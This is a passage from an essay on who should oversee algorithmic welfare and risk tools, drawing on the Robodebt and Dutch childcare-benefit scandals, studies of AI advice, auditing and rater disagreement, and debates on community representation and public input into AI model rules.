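An office could keep one decision-maker and give her a second opinion. Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Does More Advice Help?*, tested this in three experiments with 428, 516 and 336 online workers, who judged whether film reviews were positive or negative. An AI with 75% accuracy advised them. When participants also saw a second opinion on every review, they followed less of the AI's bad advice but rejected more of its good advice. Their accuracy didn't change significantly. In the first experiment, they also took longer and felt more confident when they were right.

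It made no difference whether the researchers attributed the second opinion to a person or to another AI. Lu and colleagues think the main problem was that second opinions often disagreed with the AI when it was right. In the third experiment, participants could choose whether to ask for a second opinion. Those who asked followed less of the AI's bad advice without rejecting more of its good advice, but only when the second opinions usually agreed with the AI. A caseworker who can call a colleague about a puzzling file might therefore do better than one who must read a colleague's view on all twenty flags a week. The evidence for this is thin, since film reviews are very different from benefit claims.

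Organisations can also ask somebody to argue against the group. In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) gave this job to a chatbot. They formed 120 groups of online participants, who again predicted whether defendants would reoffend. This time, they deliberately biased the risk tool by leaving Black defendants with few earlier crimes out of its training data. On the profiles used in the experiment, its predictions were correct for 37.5% of those defendants and 62.5% of the others.

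Chiang and colleagues tried four versions of the devil's advocate. Only the chatbot that challenged the tool's recommendation and kept replying during the discussion significantly raised the groups' accuracy. Chatbots that argued against the group's majority did not. None of the four significantly reduced the groups' reliance on the tool when it was wrong. The improvement came mainly on defendants similar to those in the training data, so the people the tool served worst gained the least.

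The groups that improved most didn't enjoy the experience. They performed best but rated their own performance lowest, and they found their teammates' information less useful than some other groups did. An office that judged its review panels by their members' satisfaction might abolish the ones that worked best.

In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) found that people who consulted a small panel of AIs made more accurate decisions than people who consulted one, but a larger panel brought no further gain. When nearly all the AIs agreed, people relied on them too much. A single dissenting AI reduced the pressure to conform, whereas wide disagreement confused people. If human panels work similarly, a city should probably prioritize having one member who sees the files differently over having ten members.

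### Who sits on the panel

That member's influence depends on the voting rule and on whether the others listen. Suppose some members of the invented city's panel are right about shift workers 80% of the time, perhaps because they have lived on irregular pay. The other members are still right only 40% of the time, and everyone votes independently.

| Members, out of five, who are right 80% of the time | Panel right about shift workers |
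| --- | --- |
| None | 32% |
| One | 46% |
| Two | 62% |
| Three | 77% |
| Five | 94% |

A single well-informed member improves the panel's decisions, but the panel is still wrong more often than right because the others can outvote her. She could achieve more if the panel discussed cases instead of only counting votes. If she explains why a shop worker's pay doubles in December, her colleagues may recognise the pattern in the next file and judge it correctly. Knowledge that she can't demonstrate, such as a sense that an applicant is frightened rather than evasive, would still affect only her own vote, which is one of five.

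The 80% is an assumption, and these experiments can't confirm it because they don't compare a lone reviewer with a panel of people who live under the system. The people who judged Florida defendants were online workers, and the groups that solved puzzles were students. Neither had first-hand experience of what a risk score or a wrong flag does to someone's life. The experiments do show how groups handle a machine's advice, and they give a reason to doubt that adding reviewers is enough.

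A city could make that comparison with old benefit files whose correct outcome it knows. It could give the same files to single caseworkers, panels of caseworkers, panels of claimants, and mixed panels, with and without the fraud score. It would need to report the results for shift workers separately, since an overall figure can hide the errors that matter most to them.

Even this test would cover only case decisions, because no old files contain the correct threshold. If a panel votes on the threshold, its composition matters however accurate its members are, because claimants and taxpayers have different interests.

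## Do the people closest to harm see it first?

Adding a claimant to the invented city's review panel helps only if living under the fraud tool has taught her something the caseworkers don't know. Styles and colleagues hold that the people closest to a harm can identify it first. Sylvester Johnson goes further, writing that these communities are often "the most capable diagnosticians" of algorithmic harm. But noticing a harm and diagnosing it are separate abilities. A patient usually notices a pain before the doctor does but may not know the cause, and neither of them can tell from one case whether the whole town has the same illness.

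Official inquiries into two welfare scandals, in Australia and the Netherlands, recorded who noticed what and when.

### Robodebt

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight. The Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits, had long compared the incomes people declared with the tax office's annual records. Its staff used to investigate about 20,000 of the most suspicious discrepancies a year. Under Robodebt, software took over most of this work and covered hundreds of thousands of cases. If someone didn't explain a discrepancy, the software spread their pay evenly over the period their employer had reported, often the whole year, and calculated a debt from the result.

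Suppose a shop worker earned 2,000 dollars a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits. The software would average her 26,000 dollars in pay over all 26 fortnights and find 1,000 dollars of undeclared income in every fortnight for which she had truthfully reported none. She could disprove the debt with payslips, but the reviews went back about five years, and the department had told people on its website to keep payslips for six months.

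The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) investigated how this had gone on for four years. *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023) collects the warnings public servants gave. The table combines them with the commission's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023).

| When | Who saw a problem | What happened next |
| --- | --- | --- |
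| Late 2014 | Lawyers and policy staff at the Department of Social Services advised that averaging might not fit the law, which counts income by fortnight | Human Services went on developing the scheme |
| January 2015 | Social Services officials said the scheme would need new legislation | The proposal that Cabinet approved in March didn't mention averaging |
| Early 2016 | Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, told her supervisor and a staff help desk that the department was ignoring evidence that people owed nothing | The practice continued |
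| December 2016 | Recipients reported false debts in the media, and the Australian Council of Social Service, which represents community services, told the minister that averaging was producing them | Ministers defended the scheme |
| By mid-2018 | Tribunal members, a barrister and a law professor had all criticised averaging on legal grounds | The department corrected individual cases and kept the method |
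| August 2018 | An outside law firm's draft advice was that the law didn't permit averaging | Officials never had the advice finalised |
| 2019 | Two recipients challenged their debts in the Federal Court | The Solicitor-General advised that averaging alone couldn't establish a debt, and in November the government stopped relying on it |

On this record, the people closest to the harm weren't the first to see it. Government lawyers saw the legal fault nearly two years before the full launch, by comparing the proposal with the statute. According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023), Human Services' own analysis in 2014 also found that averaging gave a different debt from a manual calculation in just over 95% of cases.

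Frontline staff noticed next. Taylor wrote that "we are being asked to commit a fraudulent act", and in January 2017 she took her concerns to the head of the department, who failed to engage with them. The Canberra Times reports that she retired in mid-2017. Riotact (2023) quotes another employee who was so worn out that they stopped questioning decisions they "knew were wrong".

Recipients and their advocates still contributed a great deal. About three months after the full launch, the Council of Social Service correctly blamed averaging. It also described problems that no lawyer would find in the statute. Some people couldn't get records from a job they had left years before, and others faced debt collectors without warning. Human Services had consulted no outside welfare groups when it designed the scheme. Consulting them would probably have exposed these practical problems sooner. It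 is less clear that consultation would have stopped the averaging, because officials were already hiding the same objection when it came from government lawyers.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One, at Human Services, intentionally misled Social Services staff who were preparing the proposal for Cabinet in 2015. The other, at Social Services, intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman in 2017. The Ombudsman reported that April that the system raised accurate debts based on the available information, and ministers then cited his report against their critics. Meanwhile, the government used the media to single out recipients who had complained. Robodebt supports what Styles and colleagues say about belief much better than what they say about proximity, because officials ignored correct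 warnings from people at every distance from the harm.

The tribunal's rulings, like the caseworker's forty overrides, corrected individual cases but didn't change the method. Tribunal members set aside debts because averaging income couldn't prove them, and the department recalculated those debts but kept averaging everyone else's income. The two court cases succeeded where the tribunal had failed because they forced the government to get the Solicitor-General's opinion on the method itself. The government eventually refunded 746 million Australian dollars to about 381,000 people.

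Official statistics didn't reveal the problem either. The department said that about 80% of its initial letters in the second half of 2016 had led to a debt, and critics took this to mean a 20% error rate. But the software could create a debt when somebody failed to reply, and by late January 2017 it had used averaging for 76% of the people in the online scheme. A large part of the 80% therefore came from the software counting its own estimates as debts.

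### The Dutch childcare-benefits affair

Dutch parents who paid for childcare received an allowance in advance and had to show later that they had paid their own share. If they couldn't, the tax office reclaimed the whole year's allowance, even when the error was small. Some families received about 30,000 euros a year and had to repay several years of it.

The Venice Commission's *Opinion on the Legal Protection of Citizens* (2021), by the Council of Europe's advisers on constitutional law, traces the warnings. Before Parliament passed the law in 2005, advisers at the Council of State warned against omitting a hardship clause. From 2011, the tax office used a self-learning risk model to choose which applications to examine, with citizenship as one of the indicators. After a large benefit fraud was discovered in 2013, a new anti-fraud team assumed that 80% of the recipients it investigated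 were guilty. In 2014, the tax office stopped the allowances of more than 200 families, according to NL Times' *Dutch Tax authority ignored children's rights when abolishing childcare allowance*.

Parents objected and went to court, and some won. The tax office appealed, and the highest administrative court upheld its all-or-nothing rule. In 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of 232 families and recommended compensation, which the authorities didn't actively offer. That year the tax office's chief legal adviser described serious problems in an internal memo. Officials left the memo out of the file where it belonged, and Parliament didn't see the full text until December 2020.

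The affair began to end when lawyers for the parents, journalists, the Ombudsman and individual members of Parliament kept asking questions. In October 2019 the highest administrative court reversed its interpretation and required proportionality. In July 2020 the data protection authority found that the risk system had relied on discriminatory data about citizenship. The government resigned in January 2021.

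This case is better evidence than Robodebt that the people closest to harm see it first. Parents knew that the repayments were ruinous and out of proportion years before the highest court agreed. They were much less able to explain what had happened. A parent with a foreign background might have suspected discrimination, but the list of indicators was inside the tax office. The model was also only part of the cause. It selected people for checks, while the tax office's reading of the law turned a small discrepancy into a huge debt. If the office had deleted the model and checked people at random, it would still have ruined families, though different ones.

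### Harms that people learn about too late

People can't warn anyone about a process they don't know they're in. In Robodebt's 2015 pilot, about 60% of recipients didn't respond when the department tried to contact them. When the scheme expanded, the department often wrote to old addresses or to online accounts that people had stopped checking.

Michigan's MiDAS system, which made fraud findings automatically from October 2013 until 2015, had the same defect, so people could first learn of a finding against them from a deduction in their wages. Each person it accused could then say that they hadn't committed fraud, but nobody could tell from their own case how often the system was wrong. It took an audit to measure that and to show that findings with human involvement were wrong less often.

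Some people never learn that an algorithm has harmed them. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined software that American hospitals used to choose patients for an extra-care programme. They had the records of about 50,000 patients at one large hospital, including each patient's score, illnesses and medical costs. At the score that automatically qualified patients for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same help.

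The software predicted how much a patient would cost, and its developers treated cost as a measure of need. It didn't use race as an input, but American hospitals and doctors spend less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, partly because Black patients have less access to care. The lower spending made Black patients look healthier than they were. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would have raised the Black share of patients who automatically qualified from 17.7% to 46.5%.

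A patient the hospital didn't choose received no refusal letter and had nothing to appeal. To see the bias, she would have needed her own score, other people's scores and everybody's medical history. Her doctor might have thought she deserved a place, but would have struggled to tell whether her omission was part of a pattern. However, if the developers had asked about Black patients' experience of getting less care before building the software, they might have learned that cost was a poor target.

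### How many cases it takes

Even when people learn about errors, they may know too few cases to compare groups. Suppose a tool is wrong about 6% of shift workers and 4% of other applicants. Someone who knows fifty people in each group would expect to hear of three errors among the shift workers and two among the others, a difference too small to support an accusation.

A standard calculation gives the number of cases needed in each group. It allows a 5% chance of announcing a difference when there is none (the source of the 1.96) and asks for an 80% chance of detecting the real difference (the source of the 0.84):

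n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.06 × 0.94 + 0.04 × 0.96) ÷ (0.06 − 0.04)² ≈ 1,860

The second bracket measures how much the results vary by chance, and the divisor is the square of the difference between the two rates. If the invented city flags 250 shift workers a year, it would need more than seven years to collect enough flags, and it would have to check whether each one was correct.

Large differences are much easier to find. If the tool is wrong about 60% of shift workers and 20% of everyone else, the same formula shows that about twenty cases per group are enough. A welfare adviser who helps three hundred flagged applicants a year could notice that difference in a few months. She would still have to be careful, because wrongly flagged people are more likely to seek her help. If shift workers are also more likely to ask for help, her caseload will exaggerate their share of the errors. The city's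 full records would correct for this if someone had checked the cases of people who never complained.

### Users who test the system themselves

People can get more evidence by pooling their cases or running their own tests. Shen, DeVos and colleagues (2021) call this "everyday algorithm auditing" in a paper of that name. They argue that ordinary users, even if they don't know how the algorithm works, can find harmful behaviour that formal audits miss, because they encounter it in situations that auditors didn't think to test.

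One of their cases is Twitter's software for cropping photographs. In 2020 a user noticed that the preview of a picture showed him, a white man, and cut out his Black colleague. Other users then posted pictures of Black and white people in different arrangements to see whom the software would keep. Twitter's researchers tested the software for racial bias in *Image Cropping on Twitter* (Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra, 2021). In comparisons between a Black and a white person, it favoured the white person about 54% of the time, compared with 50% under equal treatment. The company largely stopped cropping photographs automatically.

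The users were right about the direction of the bias, but their most striking examples made it look far larger than it was. Confirming a rate of 54% takes about 1,200 pairs, by a calculation similar to the one above. Twitter could test that many in an afternoon, but it seems to have needed the users to show that the question was urgent.

In *Toward User-Driven Algorithm Auditing* (2022), DeVos and colleagues used interviews, diaries and workshops to study how users search for algorithmic bias. Participants' own experiences of prejudice strongly influenced what they tested and how they interpreted the results, and discussing the results with other users helped them understand them. This partly supports treating lived experience as expertise, since it helped participants decide what to test. It also means that a group of testers may overlook a bias that none of them has experienced.

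Later work has tried to make users' reports more useful to developers. *WeAudit* (Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested a system that helps users compare the outputs of image generators, discuss them with others and write up what they find. The system helped people notice possible harms and describe them in ways developers could act on, though these reports don't measure how often a harm occurs.

A benefit office's tool is harder to audit this way. Anyone could upload two photographs to Twitter, but a claimant can't send the city two applications that differ only in her working hours without risking an accusation of fraud. The city would have to provide a test version of the tool.

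### When raters disagree about harm

When people disagree about whether a remark is insulting or an image is offensive, there may be no document, such as a payslip or medical record, to settle who is right. Companies pay people to label such material, then use the labels to train and test their systems, so it matters whether the labelers' backgrounds affect how they label it.

The people closest to harm do see it first, at least on average. For *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), Kumar and colleagues had 17,280 people rate social media comments. LGBTQ+ people, young adults and people who had experienced harassment were more likely than others to call a randomly chosen comment toxic. For *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), Rastogi and colleagues collected ratings of about 1,000 AI-generated images from more than 600 people, balanced across thirty combinations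 of age, gender and ethnicity. The groups differed significantly in how harmful they found the images, and the differences depended on the kind of content.

People who have experienced harassment may recognise threats that others miss. They may also have a lower threshold for calling something toxic, which would make them flag more harmless comments. Telling these explanations apart requires comparing the ratings with an independent standard of harm, which doesn't exist for many comments. A company can still give more weight to the judgment of the people an insult targets, but that is a choice about whose standard to use.

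Demographic groups also predict an individual's views only roughly. Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, trained language models to predict how individuals would rate text in five tasks. Telling the models a rater's age, gender and other characteristics seemed to help, but most of the gain came from the models learning individual raters' habits. A panel with one member from each group could therefore miss much of the disagreement within those groups.

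### The warnings that proved wrong

Inquiries begin with a failure and look for people who predicted it. They have little reason to collect warnings about systems that turned out to work, so the record makes critics of every kind look more reliable than they are, including the lawyers and public servants in the Robodebt table.

Suppose the invented city runs forty algorithmic tools, of which four do serious harm. Community groups object to all four, but also to twelve of the other thirty-six, so only four of their sixteen warnings are right. An inquiry into the four failures would find that the groups had warned the city about each one, but it would miss the twelve false alarms because it wouldn't examine those tools.

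The record is also biased because a harm that nobody notices is unlikely to get an inquiry. If the city had a fifth harmful tool that failed to offer people help, and nobody noticed, it wouldn't appear among the failures, and the community's detection rate would still look perfect.

Researchers rarely measure how often communities raise false alarms. Measure, Meme Styles's organisation, could do so in its current pilot, in which community teams check AI-written text for stereotyping, erasure, invented facts and other faults. The teams use a form that prompts them to look for five kinds of harm, so they will probably find some even in acceptable text. Measure could test this by mixing in passages that independent readers had already judged acceptable and counting how many the teams reject.

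How much false alarms matter depends on what a warning triggers. If four of sixteen warnings are right and the city only has to investigate and reply, the warnings are well worth having, because twelve unnecessary investigations are a small burden compared with four undetected disasters. If each warning instead switches off a tool for six months, the city loses the benefit of twelve tools that worked. Evidence that supports a right to demand an investigation may therefore be too weak to support an immediate veto.

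### Which harms proximity reveals

The faults below could all occur in the invented benefit office. The numbers of cases come from the formula above.

| Fault | Can claimants notice it? | What would establish it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The tool counts wages that a claimant never earned | Yes, if they see the calculation | One set of payslips |
| People can't upload documents from a phone | Yes | A few people trying it |
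| A held payment leads to missed rent | Yes, usually before the office does | Claimants' accounts, then a count of how many it affects |
| The tool is wrong about 60% of shift workers and 20% of others | Probably, if they or an adviser compare cases | About 20 checked cases per group |
| The tool is wrong about 6% of shift workers and 4% of others | No | About 1,860 checked cases per group |
| The tool uses citizenship to select people | They may suspect it | Access to the tool's inputs |
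| The tool leaves some people off a list for extra help | Rarely | Records of who needed help and who was offered it |
| The city has no legal power to hold the payments | Not without legal knowledge | A lawyer reading the statute |

First-hand experience is best at revealing harms that people can feel and connect to a particular decision, and worst at revealing small differences between groups and failures to provide help. A specialist may find a fault in the law or the code before the system has harmed anyone, as happened with Robodebt.

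Statisticians can compare only the groups that the records distinguish, so they also depend on claimants. If the city's files contain age and postcode but not working hours, an analyst could study all 10,000 applications without finding that the tool fails shift workers. A shift worker would first have to tell the analyst what to count.

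## Who counts as the community, and who speaks for it?

Claimants can't use a vote to decide who may elect or sit on a claimants' board, because they would first have to know who may take part in that vote. Political philosophers call this the boundary problem, and countries face it too. *Democracy for the 21th century* (2015) mentions the conflict in Northern Ireland, where the majority could differ depending on whether the voters were those of Northern Ireland, the whole island or the whole United Kingdom.

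The usual answer is the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. The phrase "affected community" implies a similar principle. Goodin (2007), in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives*, accepts the principle but finds that it leads to a very large electorate.

### From the affected to everyone

Goodin distinguishes the people a decision affects from those it binds. A government's fishing quota binds only its own fishermen but also affects foreign ones. He concludes that the electorate should be defined by people's interests, and that borders are at best a rough guide to those interests.

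Who a decision affects often depends on what is decided. Suppose the invented city is deciding whether to lower its threshold and flag a second thousand applicants, and only those actually affected may vote. The second thousand should have a vote only if the city lowers the threshold, so nobody can identify the voters until the vote is over. Goodin's solution is to include everyone any option could affect.

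But somebody also chose the options. The city could have voted on rewriting the form, or on spending the tool's budget on school meals, and each would have affected other people. Lagerspetz (2015) notes in *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* that a dollar or an hour spent on one thing could always have gone to something else. Goodin accepts that the ideal therefore means "giving virtually everyone everywhere a vote on virtually everything decided anywhere". Since that is impossible, he suggests limiting what a group may decide, or making it compensate the outsiders it harms.

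Lagerspetz objects that people turned to the principle to find out where to draw boundaries, and they can't learn that from Goodin's version. He also rejects Goodin's claim that including too many people does no harm. Goodin reasons that people with nothing at stake would vote at random and cancel each other out, leaving the decision to those who care. Lagerspetz replies that people often vote out of prejudice or a wish to interfere in other people's lives. Even random votes wouldn't cancel exactly. If a million people flipped coins, the two sides would typically differ by around 1,000 votes, so a unanimous group of 1,000 affected people would still lose about one time in six.

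He concludes that being seriously affected usually gives someone a right to be heard, to complain or appeal, and sometimes to demand that the decision-maker reconsider. He thinks an equal vote needs a further reason, which citizens have because their government acts in their name. On this view, claimants could insist on an answer from the city, but the council would still decide.

That is a serious problem for anyone who bases community authority only on a system's effects on people. A supporter could reply that the city doesn't need a perfect boundary, only one that is better than leaving the decision to the agency. This seems reasonable, but the supporter then has to justify the choice of boundary, because different boundaries can produce different decisions.

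### Five possible communities

The city has at least five candidates.

| Candidate | Number | Reason to include them | Difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged applicants | 1,000 a year | They wait for their money | The group changes with the threshold and includes people committing fraud |
| People wrongly refused | Unknown | They suffer the worst error | If the city knew who they were, it could simply pay them |
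| All applicants | 10,000 a year | The tool scores all of them | Nine in ten never get a flag |
| People who gave up applying | Unknown | Fear of a flag may have put them off | Nobody has a list of them |
| Adult residents | 200,000 | They pay for the tool and for undetected fraud | They outnumber applicants by about nineteen to one |

*AI backlash is brewing* (Institute for Human Rights and Business, 2026) recommends replacing "stakeholders" with "rights-holders", meaning people whose lives and interests an AI system materially affects, often without their knowledge or consent. The change would help exclude the tool's vendor, which has a stake in the tool but doesn't rely on it for benefit payments, but it doesn't help the city choose between applicants and taxpayers.

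### When the community disagrees

Suppose the city chooses all 10,000 applicants as the community, and 1,000 of them belong to a language minority. (This is a different group from the 1,000 applicants the present tool flags.) Caseworkers now wrongly refuse 5% of each group, or 450 people in the majority and 50 in the minority. The city is considering a new tool that reads applicants' written answers. Tests suggest it would cut wrongful refusals to 270 (3%) in the majority but raise them to 120 (12%) in the minority. The total would fall from 500 to 390.

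If all the applicants vote to reduce their own risk, the tool wins by 9,000 votes to 1,000.

Some philosophers would give more votes to people with more at stake. Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, imagine three people voting on three proposals. Each proposal matters enormously to a different person, who supports it, and very little to the other two, who oppose it. With equal votes, all three proposals fail by two to one, and everyone loses on the question they care about most. If votes are proportional to how much each decision affects the voter, all three pass.

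Weighted votes wouldn't protect the language minority, though. The tool lowers each majority applicant's risk of wrongful refusal by two percentage points and raises each minority applicant's risk by seven. If votes are weighted in those proportions, the majority has 9,000 × 2 = 18,000 votes and the minority has 1,000 × 7 = 7,000. The majority still wins, because this weighting compares the 180 people the tool would help with the 70 it would harm. The minority would win only if a wrongful refusal counted more than about 2.6 times as much for its members, perhaps because they find it harder to appeal in a second language.

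Angell and Huseby discuss two other ways to weight votes, and reject both. Brighouse and Fleurbaey would adjust people's voting weight according to how badly off they are, which might give the minority the extra 2.6. Goodin and Tanasoca would give everyone the same total voting power to divide among the decisions that affect them. If each applicant had ten votes for ten decisions, and the majority spread theirs evenly, the minority could put all of theirs into this decision and win by 10,000 to 9,000, but they would have no votes left for the other nine.

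Someone also has to measure the stakes. Lagerspetz points out that Swedish and Finnish local elections once gave voters between one and a hundred votes, depending on how much tax they paid, and that defenders of such systems also argued that public decisions affected some people more than others. Angell and Huseby answer that a larger sum of money isn't necessarily a stronger interest, and that autonomy may matter more to people who have little of it. That answer is persuasive for a billionaire's investments but less useful to a benefit office where claimants, taxpayers and officials disagree about how bad a six-week wait is. They would have to settle that disagreement before they could count the votes.

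A veto would let the minority block the tool even if the majority wanted it. In the short term, the majority would face 180 wrongful refusals that the tool could have prevented. But the veto would also give the city a reason to look for another option, such as using the tool for the majority and leaving minority applications to the caseworkers. That would reduce wrongful refusals to 270 + 50 = 320, fewer than under either option on the ballot.

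A rights floor would set a limit that no vote can override, such as a maximum wrongful refusal rate of 6% for any group. At 12%, the tool would exceed that limit, even if nobody from the minority attended the meeting. *Defining the demos* (2012) supports this general approach. It criticises the idea that everyone affected must have a vote, and shifts the focus from who decides to what they may permissibly do.

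| Rule | Result | Wrongful refusals a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One vote each | Tool approved, 9,000 to 1,000 | 390 |
| Votes weighted by change in risk | Tool approved, 18,000 to 7,000 | 390 |
| Ten votes each for ten decisions | Tool rejected if the minority spends every vote on it | 500 |
| Minority veto | Tool rejected, or used only for the majority | 500 or 320 |
| Floor of 6% for every group | Tool rejected, or used only for the majority | 500 or 320 |

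Somebody has to set the level of the floor and choose which groups it covers. A floor for language groups, for example, wouldn't protect shift workers. A veto needs a person or body entitled to use it on the minority's behalf, though it doesn't require a number fixed in advance.

### The people who get into the room

The person most likely to speak for the language minority is someone who can follow a council meeting in the majority's language. That person can probably also fill in the form easily, so the tool may work quite well for them.

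The philosopher Olúfẹ́mi O. Táíwò calls the general problem elite capture. His book *Elite Capture* (2022) describes how the better-off members of a group tend to gain control of projects and resources meant for everyone. He accepts that a person's social position shapes what they know. But in the book, and in a 2020 essay on "being-in-the-room privilege", he criticises the habit of deferring to whichever member of a marginalised group happens to be present. Schools, employers and wealth have already helped determine who is present, so deference can increase the influence of people who were doing comparatively well, while people who are absent gain nothing. He would rather people worked together to change the conditions that keep others out.

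Birhane, Isaac and colleagues (2022) similarly warn in *Power to the People?* that an invitation to participate always leaves some people out, typically the very worst-off, who can't read well, have no time to look for such opportunities or don't belong to the right networks. The word "community" can also hide differences in power. Their historical example is British colonial rule in Africa in the 1920s, which worked through local chiefs. Officials could present this as local participation, while the chiefs' authority helped to enforce colonial rules.

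A fluent member of the language minority might still argue very well for her neighbours. But the city couldn't find out whether she did by asking her, and it would have a reason to prefer a spokesperson who caused it no trouble.

Participation can also become unpaid work that makes a project look respectable. Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, call this "participation-washing". They point out that machine learning already depends on many people who never agreed to take part, such as photographers whose pictures researchers collected from the web, or users who classify images to prove they aren't robots. They also describe cities that require public workshops before granting building permits, where the experts who run the workshops sometimes ignore what people told them.

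Claimants who spent their evenings testing the fraud tool could face both problems. Their work would improve a product that the vendor also sells to forty other cities, and the vendor could advertise the tool as community-tested. Volunteers collect text in African languages for machine translation, and Birhane and colleagues similarly worry that companies could use it to build profitable products that do little for the people who speak those languages.

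Sloane and colleagues recommend asking for consent, letting people opt out and offering to pay those who contribute. They also say that a product needs new participation when it moves to a new setting, so the consent of claimants in one city wouldn't cover the other forty.

### Is broad participation the right remedy?

These criticisms could all lead to better participation. Himmelreich (2022), in *Against “Democratizing AI”*, opposes the more general demand for more people to take part in more decisions about AI. He gives five reasons: the demand is weakly justified, overlaps with existing government, uses a lot of resources in ways that lead to injustice, creates moral oversights of its own, and is the wrong kind of response to the injustices that motivate it.

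Maas and Moreno Inglés (2024) explain the first reason in *Beyond Participatory AI*. Democratic participation is expensive and slow, and may produce worse-informed decisions, so it needs a justification. Coercive power, pervasive effects on people's lives, or their involvement in a shared scheme of cooperation could justify it. Himmelreich thinks AI adds none of these. A benefit office, for example, could already coerce people before it bought any software. If voters already control the office through the council, a separate vote on the software would be redundant.

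Maas and Moreno Inglés reply that people can't realistically opt out of AI once hospitals, banks and courts depend on it, and that this is also a form of coercion. They add that developers build values into a system when they define a term like "fair", so the system's effects don't come only from the society around it.

An applicant in the invented city can't choose a benefit office that doesn't use a fraud tool. This shows that somebody with democratic authority should control the tool, but not that it should be the claimants rather than the council. Robodebt is stronger evidence against the redundancy argument, because Australia had a parliament, an ombudsman and a tribunal, and the scheme still ran for four years. But Himmelreich could use the same case. He wants to improve the democratic quality of administration, and honest officials who passed on legal advice might have stopped Robodebt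 without a claimants' vote. Green's requirement of public approval would fit Himmelreich's alternative fairly well.

*Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* takes a middle position, proposing indirect democratic oversight because direct participation might be too costly and burden citizens. It also suggests that AI could make it easier for people to contest decisions about themselves. In *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) reject eight common sceptical arguments as misconceptions and note that people still disagree about what "democratizing AI" means. Himmelreich's position is narrower than his title suggests, since he says the question is less whether to democratise AI than how.

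### Choosing representatives

If the city does want a board, it can make capture harder by drawing the members by lot. This stops officials from picking agreeable people and confident people from volunteering. The board's makeup still depends on which list the city draws from. If it draws twenty names from the 200,000 adult residents, there is a 36% chance that the board contains no applicant and a 90% chance that it contains nobody from the language minority. If it draws twenty names from the 10,000 applicants, the chance of having nobody from the minority falls to 12%.

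The city could adjust the draw so that the board matches the applicants in age, sex and language, but somebody would have to decide which features to match. *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow* compares such a panel to a map, which can't include every detail. An organiser who had never heard of the shift workers' problem wouldn't think to match the board for working hours.

People whose names come up can also refuse, and those with two jobs or small children have more reason to. Paying members would help. At 25 dollars an hour, twenty members meeting for three hours a month would cost 18,000 dollars a year. The city would have to exclude this money from its income checks, because an irregular fee could get a claimant flagged. It should also fix the fee in advance, so that officials can't cut it after a vote they dislike.

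A person chosen by lot has no mandate from anyone. Lagerspetz argues that being represented counts as participating only if the people represented can authorise their representative. Membership organisations such as trade unions can provide this, because members can instruct their delegate and replace her if she ignores them. Birhane and colleagues recount that one of the Scandinavian projects at the origin of participatory design helped unions learn about new technologies and bargain with employers over them. Unlike a newly drawn panel, a union also has members who remember what an agency promised three years ago.

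But many claimants belong to no organisation, and an organisation that does exist may put its own members first. IHRB sees the same difficulty in community benefit agreements, which are enforceable contracts between a developer, such as a data-centre company, and the people who live nearby. These agreements can turn consultation into negotiation, but how well they work depends on the community's capacity and bargaining power, which vary widely.

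Another method reserves seats for particular groups. Lagerspetz notes that organisations outside electoral politics often give interest groups representatives on their governing bodies, without giving every individual equal power. Maas and Moreno Inglés prefer representative groups to involving everybody, and they want the people affected to be able to refuse a system before anyone develops it. In the invented city, the language minority might elect four of the board's twenty members, but the other sixteen could outvote them. Reserved seats therefore protect a minority much better when they come with a veto or a rights floor.

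The city could combine these methods in a board made up of delegates from claimants' organisations and paid members drawn by lot from the applicants, with minimum protections that neither group could vote away. The board would need interpreters and staff, and it would answer Himmelreich's complaint about cost only if it prevented enough harm to justify the expense.

### Asking the public to write a model's rules

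AI companies that consult people about their models' behaviour usually look for a sample of the public. Young warns that this can produce very abstract answers. She cites community forums in which Meta and Stanford asked thousands of people around the world questions such as whether users should have romantic relationships with chatbots.

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit research group, invited about 1,000 American adults to help write a constitution for a chatbot, a list of principles used in its training. Participants voted on one another's proposals through Polis, an online platform that groups people by how they vote, and the organisers kept proposals with broad support across the groups. About half of the ideas in the public constitution overlapped with those in Anthropic's own. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the public version, which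 showed less social bias on a standard test than a model trained on the company's version. In 2024, Anthropic said that it had added one principle from the project, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models.

Looking for agreement across groups stops a majority from imposing a rule that another group strongly opposes. It also tends to remove a minority's demand if the majority dislikes it. A very small minority might not appear as a group, since a representative sample of 1,000 people would contain only about five people from a minority that makes up 0.5% of the population.

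OpenAI has also tried public consultation through its Democratic Inputs programme, which funded ten teams in 2023 to design ways for the public to take part. For *Bringing AI participation down to scale*, Moats and Ganguly (2025) interviewed some of the teams and found that the projects shared several largely unspoken assumptions. They encourage other forms of participation, perhaps from outside the technology industry.

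In 2025, OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries to review how its models behaved on questions where people's values differ. It compared their preferences with its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. One of its models graded how relevant each conversation was to each section of the Model Spec, and OpenAI calculated agreement for a section from the conversations with the top grade. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports 80% agreement overall and a change to the guidelines on political content. OpenAI adopted some of the proposed changes and declined others, citing practical difficulties.

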